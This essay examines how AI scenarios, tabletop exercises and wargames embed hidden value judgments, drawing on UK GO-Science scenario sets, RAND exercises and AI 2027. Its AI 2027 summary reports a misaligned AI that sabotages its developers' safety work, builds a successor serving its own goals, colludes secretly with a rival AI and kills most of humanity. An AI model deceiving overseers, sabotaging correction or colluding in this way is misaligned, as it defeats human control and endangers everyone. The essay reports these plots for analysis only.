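# Hidden value judgments in AI scenarios and wargames, and how to find and test them

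## How AI scenarios, tabletop exercises and wargames are made

A scenario is a detailed account of how the future could go, written to inform decisions. Governments, companies and research groups use scenarios when they cannot forecast the future with much confidence. They also run two kinds of live exercise for the same purpose. In a tabletop exercise, participants play decision-makers and discuss how to respond to a scripted crisis. In a wargame, opposing players make moves, and an umpire (a person, a rule or a computer program) determines what happens after each one.

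Scenarios, tabletop exercises and wargames now also cover advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They contain claims about the technology, such as how fast it will improve, and value judgments about who should make the decisions, what counts as a good outcome and which actors are rational. Authors make many of these judgments while still building the work, through choices that look purely technical. They state some and leave others unstated, perhaps without noticing them.

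*The Field of Scenarios*, by Goeminne and Mutombo, traces the first scenarios to Herman Kahn's work in the 1950s at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US armed forces. Royal Dutch Shell then took the method into business. Computing researchers took it up late. In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) searched a large computing library for papers from the previous ten years that used scenarios to explore an emerging technology, and found 59. Of these, 21 were mainly about AI, and all but one of those appeared in 2022 or later.

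### Five forms, with an example of each

The best-known single forecast story about AI is *AI 2027*, published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit. It gives one account, with dates, of what its authors thought likely to happen. They wrote it through to an ending, scrapped it and wrote it again, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They say they were not aiming for any particular ending. After writing one, they added a second branch from roughly the same premises because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome.

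In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a recommended future that describes what the group thinks should happen. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction", though it considers the scenario plausible enough to aim for. Axios' *First look* (2026) introduced it to the public as a proposal to delay superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task) until 2040.

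A scenario set consists of several contrasting scenarios built from the same list of uncertainties. For example, *AI Scenarios 2030*, published by the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) in June 2026, describes five futures, from "Slow Burn", in which AI progress slows, to "Take-Off", in which it accelerates sharply. GO-Science does not estimate how likely any of them is.

RAND's "Day After AGI" series is an example of a tabletop exercise. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI at or above human level across most cognitive tasks. Rich Girven of RAND reports 52 two-hour sessions in about a year, each using one of nine crises. Participants played for more than 1,400 hours in total, which works out at thirteen or fourteen players a session. In the "Two Moonshots" crisis, China announces a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months, while a US company claims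 to have reached it already and asks Washington for support.

In the wargame Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies that compete to develop AI. The game grew out of Shahar Avin's review of the ways people explore AI futures, from novels to opinion polls. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) found weaknesses in all of them. Individual experts tend to predict poorly, and surveys of experts record what people believe but not why. Avin thought participatory methods, including role-play, were perhaps the most promising, as long as they are realistic and use data.

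In a written scenario, the author chooses every event. In a tabletop exercise or wargame, the designer leaves some of those choices to the players but makes others, such as the opening crisis, the list of roles and when play stops. The designer's values may therefore still have shaped a result that the players reached freely.

### Predictive, exploratory and normative scenarios

Futures researchers classify scenarios in several ways. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) gives a widely cited classification based on what the user needs to know. Predictive scenarios cover what will happen, and exploratory scenarios ("explorative" in the paper) cover what can happen. The paper reserves the term "normative" for scenarios about how to reach a specific target.

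Each category has two types, which Goeminne and Mutombo explain in more detail. A predictive scenario is either a forecast of the most likely development or a "what-if", a description of what would follow from a specified event. An exploratory scenario is external if it covers only factors outside the user's control, and strategic if it also covers what the user might do. A normative scenario is preserving if adjustments to the present system are enough to reach the target, and transforming if the present structure prevents this and has to change.

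By this scheme, *AI 2027* is predictive. Most of it is a forecast, and it becomes something like a what-if where its two endings diverge. The GO-Science set is exploratory and external, because it leaves out any policy intervention by the UK government. *AI 2040* is normative, and it is also transforming because so much has to change in it. RAND's exercises come closest to the strategic type. None of these fits is perfect, and Goeminne and Mutombo expect most real scenarios to be hybrids.

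The term "normative scenario" is narrower than it sounds. *Target-seeking (normative) scenarios*, from the intergovernmental biodiversity body IPBES, uses it for a scenario that begins with a clear objective, such as a given extent of natural habitat, and then compares pathways to it. But a scenario of any type can contain a normative assumption, which is any premise about what is good, permitted or owed, or about whose interests or authority count. Suppose a forecaster ends a story when one country wins a technological race, and calls this a success without mentioning people elsewhere. The story is still predictive in the sense of Börjeson and colleagues, but it contains a normative assumption about whose interests count.

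The target-seeking form is in one respect the more open of the two, because the target comes first, where a reader can dispute it. But Goeminne and Mutombo observe that authors who use backcasting, which means working backwards from a desired future, mostly take the target from outside, for example from a formal study or a survey of stakeholders. The reader then sees the target but not the argument for it.

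Barnett and colleagues quote Selin's 2006 remark that scenarios are "always selective and political". Scenarios are plainly selective, since nobody can write down every future. That they are always political is a stronger claim, and assessing it requires looking at how authors choose what to include.

### From the question to the uncertainties

Peter Schwartz described a widely used method for making exploratory scenarios, which Goeminne and Mutombo summarise in five steps. Scenario writers choose a question, list the forces that affect it, separate what seems fixed from what is uncertain, rank the uncertain forces and keep two or three as a framework, and write the stories. In practice they must also choose a date, characters, an ending and an audience.

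The first step is to choose a question. GO-Science asked how AI could develop by 2030 and what this would mean for the UK. RAND's team asked what decisions and capabilities a government might need on the way to AGI. The AI Futures Project, in its second scenario, asked what the US and China ought to do. All three questions are reasonable, and the choice between them depends on whose problem the author wants to help with, because no fact about AI makes one of them the right one to ask.

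The choice of time horizon is partly technical. Forecasts work best over short periods, while backcasting studies often look 25 to 50 years ahead to allow time for real change. But the horizon also determines which consequences a scenario includes. In "Slow Burn", AI causes less disruption than expected by 2030. GO-Science adds a short outlook to 2040, in which the same slow progress could leave institutions unprepared for a sudden breakthrough and make it more likely that China overtakes the US as the leader in AI. The scenario looks milder without this outlook, and evidence cannot settle how much weight the later problems should have relative to the calmer years before them.

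Scenario developers then choose which uncertainties to explore. The standard advice, which the Dutch public health institute RIVM also gives in its foresight handbook, is to rank driving forces by importance and uncertainty. Uncertainty depends mostly on evidence, but a force is important only to someone or for some purpose. Goeminne and Mutombo write that choosing the main forces involves many implicit normative issues, which discussions of scenario development generally leave out.

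Work by van 't Klooster and van Asselt describes three attitudes to the forces, or axes, on which scenarios are built. Some practitioners treat the axes as a backbone. They believe that the most important uncertainties exist independently of the group and that a good method will find them. Others treat the axes as a building scaffold, an arbitrary device that makes the stories differ enough and should be removed afterwards. Others again treat them as a foundation, which a group chooses by weighing arguments for and against each candidate, and which must stay visible because the scenarios depend on it. The backbone view is the hardest to reconcile with practice, because scenario makers choose different axes for the same subject. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has five scenarios for advanced AI, like GO-Science, but places them on two axes, the speed of progress and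 the concentration of development. GO-Science's axes include jobs and international cooperation. Both choices are defensible, but a reader worried mainly about employment will find GO-Science's much more useful.

GO-Science openly calls its framing "deliberately techno-political" and warns that the uncertainties it selected do not explicitly focus on effects on society. Policymakers who care about loneliness, inequality or the quality of work may have to develop those topics themselves.

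### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

The office's first set of scenarios shows the next step especially clearly. Its staff built the set quickly in 2023 to feed into the UK's AI Safety Summit that November, and the government released it in April 2025. According to GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), the team grouped 27 smaller uncertainties into five: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; and geopolitical context. For each of the five, they wrote two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030.

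Five uncertainties with two possible outcomes each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team tested each outcome against every other and removed combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. They conceded that limiting each uncertainty to two outcomes was an "unrealistically binary simplification", but they used it only to narrow the field and put the detail back when they wrote the narratives.

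If the team decides that two outcomes from different axes cannot occur together, that one decision removes eight of the 32 futures, because the other three axes can still vary in 2³ = 8 ways. There are 40 such pairs, and ruling out four of them can be enough to get from 32 futures to 13. The team can use evidence to judge whether a pair is plausible, but evidence helps much less in deciding how implausible a future has to be before a government may ignore it. One might well keep an unlikely catastrophe on the list while dropping a nuisance that is just as unlikely.

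Experts then voted on the 13 to help identify five that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting". One could roughly measure diversity by counting the axes on which two scenarios differ, but there is no such measure of how interesting a scenario is, so the result will depend on who votes. GO-Science drew its experts, more than 70 over the whole project, from academia, industry and government departments. It also commissioned a small public engagement exercise, but the participants discussed the five finished scenarios and did not help choose them.

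The team also left out any future that was largely benign. The scenarios had to be free of new UK policy so that officials could test policies against them, and most of the experts thought a good outcome would require policy. The 2026 update suggests that this second reason was less compelling than it looked. The new set still excludes new UK policy, yet it includes "Augmented Growth", in which labour markets adapt, AI systems are mostly secure and the economy booms. GO-Science says it added this scenario to give "a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities". The evidence had changed in three years, and the office rewrote all of it, but the choice to seek balance still reflects a view about what officials ought to have in front of them, as did the earlier preference for futures that the first set calls "uncomfortable or negative".

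Otherwise GO-Science kept its method and made smaller fixes. It separated labour displacement from adoption to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with what happens to their jobs. That makes six uncertainties, and combining two extremes of each would give 64 combinations. It moved constraints, such as limits on computing power, under capability. Four of the five new scenarios closely resemble old ones, and "Augmented Growth" replaces "Unpredictable Advanced AI", whose themes went into "Take-Off".

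It also renamed "Safety" as "Security", with the stated reason that the new titles reflect the context more clearly, though the old word survives in a few places in the text. The question under the title changed too. In 2023 GO-Science asked, among other things, how well the design of AI systems "ensures AI behaviour aligns to societal values".

In 2026 the question is whether AI will "remain controllable, and act as intended", and how effectively malicious actors will exploit it. The question now covers misuse, which was previously under another heading, and no longer refers to society's values. A system that does exactly what its owner intends, against everyone else's interests, would have raised a problem under the old question but could score well under the new one.

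### Characters, endings and readers

Once the combinations are settled, scenario writers turn them into stories with characters. Avin describes a pressure in fiction to embody AI. A robot is easier to picture than a network of algorithms, so novels and films are full of robots. Scenario writers face a related temptation to focus on individuals, because a president's decision makes a better scene than a slow change in what companies buy. The people who appear in the scene then tend to look like the ones whose decisions matter. Designers of tabletop exercises have to choose these people explicitly, since each role needs a player.

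Choosing an ending is similarly difficult. Avin uses the biologist Drew Endy's phrase "the half pipe of doom" to describe how discussion of new technology tends towards the extremes of utopia and catastrophe. The need to entertain also encourages these extremes. A scenario set can avoid a dramatic finish by stopping at a fixed date, as the British one does. A single story has to finish somewhere, so its author must decide when the matter is over and whether the result deserves to be called hopeful, and facts about the technology don't help with either decision.

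Most descriptions put the choice of audience last, but it affects every earlier step. For example, it determines which factors count as external. American limits on chip exports are outside a British official's control but are a policy option for an American one. GO-Science therefore leaves the UK government's actions open and writes the conduct of the US and China into its scenarios. The choice of scenario also depends on who commissions it. In the energy sector, according to *A collective blueprint, not a crystal ball* (2021), scenarios for government agencies are mostly predictive and reflect political consensus. The British AI scenarios differ because they were written to stretch officials' assumptions.

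Those officials use the scenarios mainly to stress-test policies. A team imagines a policy in each of the five futures and asks whether it would still meet its objectives and how it would need to change. In its first set of scenarios, GO-Science also recommended backcasting, in which a government decides what future it wants and plans back from there. RAND offers its exercises as rehearsals for a crisis. Barnett and colleagues found that some computing researchers used scenarios to learn about people's needs and values, or to help marginalised groups imagine technologies of their own.

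The UK's Government Chief Scientific Adviser, Angela McLean, hopes that departments will treat the 2026 set as "a shared baseline" for their thinking about AI. There is a good case for this, because departments that plan for different futures will find it hard to agree. But a shared baseline also means that one selection of futures will influence which policies look robust across government, including in departments that didn't help make the selection.

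## What makes an assumption normative, and what keeps it hidden

A scenario's normative assumptions are about what is good or permitted and whose interests or authority count. People who agree on every fact in the scenario can still disagree about them. In "Take-Off", the British scenario with the fastest progress, the US keeps the best AI systems to itself for several months and then gives limited access to the Five Eyes, its intelligence alliance with the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Whether the US will behave like this is an empirical question that everyone will be able to answer by 2030, but the answer won't settle the normative question of whether it would be entitled to.

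Some assumptions are also modelling conveniences, which are simplifications that authors make to keep the work manageable and do not believe to be true or good. For example, GO-Science scores each of its six uncertainties from 1 to 5, although nobody believes they come in exactly five levels. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, says that decision-makers need to know whether experts disagree about facts, theoretical models or values. More data may settle a dispute about facts, and running two models side by side may settle one about method, but people who disagree about values have to argue, bargain or vote.

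Some values in a scenario belong only to its characters. In "Take-Off", governments take large risks to avoid falling behind permanently. GO-Science reports this attitude but doesn't share it, since it describes states as "behaving more recklessly". A character's value becomes the author's assumption only when the conclusion relies on it. This would happen if an author wrote about a president who puts national advantage first, and then recommended whatever best served that goal.

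### Words that describe and judge at once

"Recklessly" both describes what the states do and condemns them for it. Philosophers call such words thick, a label that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* traces to Bernard Williams. The word "bad" condemns an act but barely describes it, while "selfish" also reports that somebody put themselves well ahead of others. Williams held that facts determine when a thick term applies, and that when it does apply, somebody often has a reason to act.

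Many of the words used in AI scenarios are thick, meaning that they describe and evaluate at once. Calling a system "safe" means that it is unlikely to cause certain harms and also expresses approval, so a writer who uses the word has to decide which harms count. In "Transformation Economy", another of the GO-Science futures, AI systems are "generally safe", yet they displace a large share of cognitive workers, only half of whom find new jobs. Calling a loss a "catastrophe" ranks it as well as reporting it. A writer who uses the word for a million deaths but not for a century of dictatorship has already compared the two. Calling a company "responsible" means that it takes precautions and implies that they are the right ones, or enough of them.

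"Race" is a less obvious case. It describes several parties who each want to be first, but it also suggests that there is a finishing line with a prize, and that coming second means losing. Writers may use the word to urge a government to hurry or to urge everyone to stop, but in both cases they assume there is a prize.

Philosophers disagree about whether readers can translate thick words into neutral ones. Philippa Foot argued that anyone who accepts that an act causes offence by showing a lack of respect must also accept that it is rude, so the judgment follows from the description. The usual reply is that someone can agree that something is an overt sexual display and still refuse to condemn it as "lewd", because they do not share the sexual morality behind the word. John McDowell argued that an outsider who did not grasp why a community condemns lewdness could not predict which acts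 its members would call lewd. If he is right, no neutral description will fit every use of "safe" or "responsible" either. Readers can still learn a good deal from a borderline case, such as a system that has never malfunctioned but that the author would call unsafe.

### Four ways of hiding a value

A hidden assumption is a premise that the conclusion or framing depends on but that the text does not state as a choice. The author need not have meant to hide it.

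The simplest way to hide a value is to presuppose it while discussing something else. Anyone who answers the question "How can the US keep its lead?" by talking about chips or spending has accepted that the US should keep its lead. GO-Science handles a similar question more openly. It asks officials which scenario is "best" for the UK, with "best" in quotation marks, and then asks whether people in another part of the world would prefer a different future.

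Loaded wording expresses a value judgment through the choice of term. GO-Science's outlooks to 2040 use almost the same sentence in two scenarios. In one, slower progress could make "China" more likely to overtake the US as the global AI leader, and in the other, it could make "an adversary nation" more likely to do so. The word "adversary" adds little to the prediction, but it clearly implies that the reader should side with the US.

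A default setting is a choice built into a scale, model or set of rules, and it stays in force until somebody changes it. GO-Science plots each scenario on a chart with six axes, where higher scores lie further from the centre. This is harmless for capability, but on the labour displacement axis a high score means that AI replaces large numbers of workers. The written descriptions of the charts treat every axis as a measure of performance. They call "Slow Burn", in which job losses are limited, "weak in Capability, Adoption and especially Displacement", while the mass job losses of "Transformation Economy" count as a strong score. The scenarios treat displacement as a serious problem, so the default seems to have produced a judgment that nobody at GO-Science holds.

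Omission is the hardest to detect because there is no word or number to point to. "Augmented Growth", the scenario that GO-Science added for balance, mentions that wealthier and more technologically advanced nations pull ahead in living standards, but it doesn't describe what happens to the nations left behind. GO-Science does say that it focuses on implications for the UK, so readers have some warning. Every text leaves out a great deal, and an omission hides a value only if including the missing people or effects could change the judgment. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), a study of narratives about AI, offers questions for finding such gaps, including who the "winners" and "losers" are in a vision of the future and whether it leaves any room for human choice.

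### The replacement test

A suspicious word does not prove that anything depends on it. A reader can check by replacing the suspected value with a rival:

1. Write down the scenario's conclusion in one sentence. It may be a recommendation, a ranking or a label such as "hopeful".
2. Write down the suspected value as a premise.
3. Replace it with a serious rival, meaning a view that informed people hold and can defend, and leave every fact as it was.
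4. See whether the conclusion still follows.

If the conclusion changes, it depended on the value. If it stays the same, the value does no work, at least against that rival.

Suppose an official decides that "Augmented Growth" is the best of the five futures for the UK because the economy booms while AI systems stay secure. If the official cared most about protecting existing jobs, "Slow Burn" would rank higher, since it scores 1 for job displacement and "Augmented Growth" scores 2. The ranking therefore depends on what the official values. "Augmented Growth" would still rank above "Take-Off", which scores 5 for displacement. Reversing that order would require judging the futures almost entirely by economic growth, which in "Take-Off" matches the post-war boom. Few people would defend that ranking after reading that the AI systems in "Take-Off" have hidden goals and might threaten humanity's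 existence.

The test also helps to identify modelling conveniences. If an author replaces a five-point scale with a seven-point one, nothing important should change. If something does, the choice of scale contained a hidden assumption about facts or values. The test cannot show which of two values is right, and it covers only the alternatives a reader thinks of, which is one reason to also use more formal methods for finding assumptions.

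### Can a scenario be neutral?

Many critics of futures work share Selin's view, quoted by Barnett and colleagues, that scenarios are "always selective and political". *No future is neutral*, a short personal note, says so outright and asks who wins in a given future, who loses and whom the author has left out. The note offers little argument, but one is easy to supply. Authors can tell only a few of the countless possible futures, and they need a standard of importance to choose them. Importance depends on somebody's interests, so every scenario reflects somebody's interests and none is neutral.

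Scenario authors can describe only a few of the possible futures. GO-Science used six uncertainties with five grades each, which allowed 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, and wrote up five of them.

Authors still need a standard of importance if they try to tell only the most likely futures, because each uncertain detail makes a future less likely. "AI progress slows" is more likely than "AI progress slows after 2028 because a conflict disrupts supply chains", which is what happens in "Open Frontier". An author who cared only about probability would therefore write almost nothing. To write more, the author has to decide which details are important enough to include.

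The list of futures is also a problem. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on evaluating the risks of the most advanced AI, points out that nobody can list all the relevant events, and that probabilistic reasoning then loses much of its meaning. The paper proposes that people first imagine possible disasters and then estimate their probabilities and losses. American insurers already have to do something similar for hypothetical terrorist attacks. They assign losses to property, liability and workers' compensation policies, so a harm that no such policy covers is left out of the total. Selecting futures by probability does restrain authors, since readers can later check a forecast against events, but they still need a view of what matters.

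Another reply to the premise that importance depends on somebody's interests is that scenarios can be conditional. An author can write "if you care about British jobs, look at this one" without claiming that this future matters, and someone who cares nothing for British jobs can accept that sentence. The reply is good because it shows that an author can serve a set of interests without endorsing them. The interests can also be everyone's, in which case the scenario is not partisan at all. But the author has to state the condition, and other people can easily leave it out when they quote the scenario.

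A stronger objection to the argument comes from the German sociologist Max Weber, who distinguished finding something relevant to one's values from judging it good or bad. He agreed that reality is endless and that scholars study the parts that bear on their values. But prostitution, he noted, is as much a cultural phenomenon as religion or money, and scholars can study it without approving of it. Once they have chosen a question, their answer has to hold for people with quite different values. In the same way, an author may write about job losses because people care about jobs, without assuming that the losses are bad or that a government should prevent them. A trade union and a software company could both use the result.

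The argument therefore shows that values guide the selection of every scenario, but not that every scenario has a value judgment among its premises, which is what "political" suggests.

Weber's distinction is harder to apply to scenarios than to history. Unlike a historian, a scenario author chooses what happens as well as the topic, and the evidence seldom determines the choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*, almost everyone accepts that values affect which problems scientists choose and how people apply the results, but there is dispute about whether values also belong in gathering evidence and accepting hypotheses. When a team includes a future in a scenario set, it both chooses a topic and accepts the hypothesis that this future is plausible enough to plan for.

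### How likely is likely enough?

Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that this risk makes value judgments unavoidable in science. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and the answer depends on how bad a mistake would be. *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey 1956) illustrates this with a batch of polio vaccine and a batch of ball bearings for roller skates. Even if tests show that both batches are equally likely to be good, one might accept the bearings and reject the vaccine, because a bad vaccine could do far more harm.

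The same reasoning applies to preparing for an AI crisis. Suppose preparation costs 1 unit and would avert a loss of L units. If the crisis has probability p, preparing is worthwhile on average when p × L > 1, or p > 1/L. An official who puts the loss at 20 should therefore prepare if the chance is above 5%, and a colleague who puts it at 100 should prepare if it is above 1%. (If preparation would avert only half the loss, these thresholds double to 10% and 2%.) If both believe the chance is 3%, the official expects preparation to save 0.6 units, which is less than it costs, while the colleague expects it to save 3. They disagree about whether the crisis belongs in the plan even though they agree on its probability. Their disagreement about the loss may be partly factual, but it can also be about how much a death or a lost freedom matters.

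Jeffrey did not dispute such calculations, and even used one to show that it can be rational to act on a probability of 0.001. But he argued that they are not the scientist's job, because people use the same hypothesis for many purposes. A batch of vaccine might be good enough for pet monkeys but not for children, yet the hypothesis that it contains no active virus is the same in both cases. He concluded that scientists should report probabilities, and whoever has to act should decide what is probable enough.

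Heather Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, answers that reporting a probability only pushes the value judgment back a level, because the estimate can be wrong and somebody has to decide whether it is reliable enough. Her main example is a 1978 study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups re-examined slides of the rats' livers and came to different conclusions about how many had cancer. Classing too many doubtful slides as cancerous encourages needless regulation, and classing too few encourages weak regulation. So the scientist has to weigh health against economic costs before arriving at a probability.

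Douglas is persuasive about the slides, but a forecaster can follow much of Jeffrey's advice by publishing a full range of probabilities and letting readers apply their own thresholds. Gregor Betz, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, argues that scientists can largely avoid value judgments if they express their uncertainty carefully, using words where exact numbers would mislead. A team that publishes scenarios without likelihoods can't use this defence. GO-Science estimates no probabilities, but its team still had to decide which futures were too implausible to include. Users can't replace that threshold with their own because they don't know what it was.

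Another option is to agree on a threshold in advance. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues for doing this in decisions about developing and deploying the most advanced AI, partly because it would stop people from talking themselves into whatever level of risk suits them. The paper acknowledges that setting a threshold involves "thorny normative trade-offs" and that the risks are extremely hard to estimate, so it recommends that thresholds inform decisions but not determine them.

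### A hard case: the date of superintelligence

The date when superintelligence will arrive depends on how it is defined, even though the date looks purely factual. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that some definitions of AGI rest on implicit assumptions about what is socially valuable, and extends the idea of inductive risk from accepting hypotheses to accepting definitions. The same problem arises for superintelligence, which has to outperform the best human experts at "virtually" every cognitive task. In "Slow Burn", skilled humans remain better at building relationships and making value-based judgment calls, among other things. If a future system fell short only in those two abilities, some people would call it superintelligent and others would say it lacked what matters most.

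Forecasters can reduce the problem by choosing a more concrete milestone. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's original model used the length of coding tasks that AI can complete to estimate when this would happen. The update lists "huge weaknesses" in that method, including that nobody knows what length would correspond to the milestone. The milestone depends on one employer's preference, so it will interest some readers more than others, but whether the employer has that preference is a matter of fact.

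Once the definition is settled, the date is an empirical question, apart from the value judgments Douglas finds in any estimate. Values come in again when an author chooses a single year for a story or a plan. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2034. A government that most fears being unprepared will plan for 2029, and one that most fears wasting money will plan for 2034, without either being wrong about AI. In the replacement test, changing the government's values changes the planning date but not the forecast.

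### A hard case: a government that does not intervene

GO-Science's rule that the UK government does not intervene is a modelling convenience when the scenarios are used only to compare policies. Suppose harm is 10 units with no new policy, 6 under policy A and 4 under policy B. Policy B is better by 2 units, whatever the baseline. But the claim that policy A prevents 4 units of harm depends on the baseline of 10. Someone might argue that the right comparison is with a government that already gives its citizens the protection it owes them. If harm under that government would be 7 units, policy A prevents only 1.

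The baseline also includes more government action than it seems to. Existing government policies on tax, welfare, planning and public services continue in the scenarios, and other governments act freely. In "Take-Off", the leading US companies form a public-private partnership that controls access to the best systems. In "Augmented Growth", allies including the Five Eyes nations agree on safety standards. The UK is one of the five, so its government has presumably agreed to them.

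The rule matters most for the headline findings. GO-Science warns that AI could cause serious and perhaps existential harms "without government intervention". It also finds that AI could bring widespread benefits, but does not use that phrase for them, even though the benefits in the scenarios also arrive without new UK policy. A reader could easily conclude that the harms result from government inaction while the benefits come from AI itself. Someone who thinks that those who want to intervene bear the burden of proof would probably have stressed the benefits of non-intervention, and might have asked for a scenario in which UK policy makes things worse.

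GO-Science could reply that officials are meant to discover bad policies for themselves when they use the scenarios, and it does tell them in its guidance to ask who would gain or lose in each future. That reply is fair for stress-testing but less convincing for the headline finding, which many people will read without testing any policy.

### Values and bias

A scenario can contain values, even hidden ones, without being biased. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Torsten Wilholt's definition of preference bias, one kind of bias, as breaking a research community's conventional standards in order to reach a particular result. An author can choose to write for British officials without breaking any such standard. Changing a probability because the honest estimate would undermine the recommendation does break one, even if the author announced their values beforehand.

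This definition is hard to apply to scenarios because scenario authors share few firm standards. Many scientists reject a hypothesis only when a statistical test meets a conventional level, often 5%, and colleagues can see whether someone has broken that convention. Scenario authors have no such convention for how implausible a future must be before they may leave it out. The AI Futures Project says that it was not aiming for any particular ending in *AI 2027*. This answers the charge about motive, but readers have no agreed standard for checking the result.

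Douglas argues that values may help decide how much evidence is enough, but may not replace evidence. This rule would allow an author to include a disaster that has a 2% chance because it would be terrible, but not to raise the 2% to 20% for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes less clear cases, such as a scientist who chooses a statistical model because it is likely to favour the conclusion that would be less dangerous if wrong. A scenario author who assumes rapid AI progress because it would be worse to be caught unprepared makes a similar choice, and readers can judge it only if the author tells them the reason.

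## When forecast and recommendation share one story

An author who assumes rapid AI progress as a precaution has let advice shape a prediction. Readers need to tell the two apart because each needs a different check. A forecast is a claim about what will probably happen, which people can compare with events. A recommendation is a claim about what somebody should do. It depends on forecasts of what would follow from that action and from an alternative, and on a value judgment that the first result is better. A warning is a forecast that something bad will happen unless somebody acts, so it can turn out wrong as a forecast because people heeded it.

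One story can forecast, recommend and warn at once because storytellers seldom mark which they are doing. "The president calls Beijing and offers a deal" could mean that a president probably will do this, or should, or will do it only when it is too late. The present tense lets a storyteller leave this open, whereas the writer of a policy paper has to choose between "will", "should" and "unless". Authors also stipulate some events, which means they make them happen so that the story can continue, without claiming that they are likely or good.

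### *AI 2027* and its two endings

In *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published on 3 April 2025, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its AI research. China steals one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027, and by autumn the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is only two months behind. OpenBrain now has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human but is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones its developers tried to give it. Staff find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their work on this problem, and a whistleblower leaks their memo about it to the press. A committee of company leaders and government officials then has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

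In the ending written first, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's own goals, American officials come to rely on it, and the president turns down a Chinese offer of a pause. In 2029 the American and Chinese AI systems make a secret bargain behind a sham peace treaty. The AI they build together kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

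In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds models whose reasoning people can read. The president closes the rival American projects and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain. By April 2028 the company has a superintelligence that does what its developers intended. DeepCent's AI is misaligned and betrays the Chinese government. Around 2030 a bloodless coup in China leads to elections, and countries join a world government under obvious American control.

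The AI Futures Project says the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that its goal is predictive accuracy. In a footnote, the group adds that it hopes the events described will not happen. It repeats the disclaimer in a box just before the committee's vote and again in an appendix, where it writes that the slowdown ending makes optimistic technical assumptions and relies partly on luck.

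These labels fit some parts of *AI 2027* better than others. *AI 2027* builds its race ending by repeatedly asking what would happen next. For the slowdown ending, it asks what would be most likely to leave humans in control, so it fixes the destination first, as in backcasting. The box also makes a plain recommendation by saying that choosing to slow down is better than choosing to race.

### What the vice president took from it

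One critic argued that the disclaimers made little difference because readers broadly took *AI 2027* as a recommendation. In the critic's view, the thriller plot about China overwhelmed the concern about unsafe AI. Only an American superintelligence turns out aligned in the story, so making AI safe and beating China look like the same goal.

The critic's main evidence was a remark by the US vice president, JD Vance. In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat 2025). Six days later, in *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, Vance told Douthat that he had read the paper by "the guy that you had on". Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and asked whether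 Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." if America paused and China did not.

This is weak evidence about the effect of *AI 2027*. American policymakers had treated China as their main rival for years, so Vance may already have had this worry, and he didn't rule out a pause. But the plot does raise his question. OpenBrain's executives use the same argument against stopping Agent-4, and in the race ending they win the debate and humanity dies. In the slowdown ending, the US gives up its lead for a few months, regains it with five times DeepCent's computing power and ends up dominating the world. A reader could reasonably conclude from the first ending that racing is fatal, and from the second that America can safely slow down only if it is far enough ahead.

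Are the authors responsible for a reading like Vance's? They clearly saw the risk, or they wouldn't have repeated the disclaimer so often. In November 2025 they added a note for readers who thought the authors were sure of the date, explaining that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI at publication but that their median estimates were somewhat later. But disclaimers are easy to add, and readers probably remember the plot better.

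Changing the plot would have done more harm. If the authors honestly expected rivalry with China to drive events, playing it down to influence readers would have made the forecast worse and broken Douglas's rule that values may not replace evidence. They had more freedom in the slowdown ending. They say they looked for the most likely route to human control, but they also rewrote this ending several times, and no evidence available in 2025 could have singled out a route that ends in American world government. It seems fair to hold authors responsible for the lessons of choices like this, which the evidence left open, but not for the lessons of an honest prediction.

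### Plan A as a recommendation

*AI 2027* promised policy advice at a later date and said it would be quite different from either of the scenario's endings. *AI 2040: Plan A* gives that advice. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write both scenarios, recounts the plot of the second in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

In 2030, with AI heading for superintelligence, the US proposes joint regulation to China. The two governments take control of the supply of new AI chips, track down about 98.5% of the existing ones and put them in data centres that both sides can inspect. In the early 2030s they gradually raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as capable as the greatest human geniuses, and use these to work out how to align more powerful ones. In 2040 people trust AI enough to put it in charge of some ultimate safeguards, such as control of nuclear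 weapons, and superintelligence follows.

The label "a recommendation, not a prediction" fits the story as a whole but not every part of it. Alexander explains that America is wise in the story "by narrative fiat", while other countries have to behave believably and will obstruct America when it suits them. The American president's offer is therefore both an assumption of the story and a recommendation to real presidents, while China's acceptance is a prediction.

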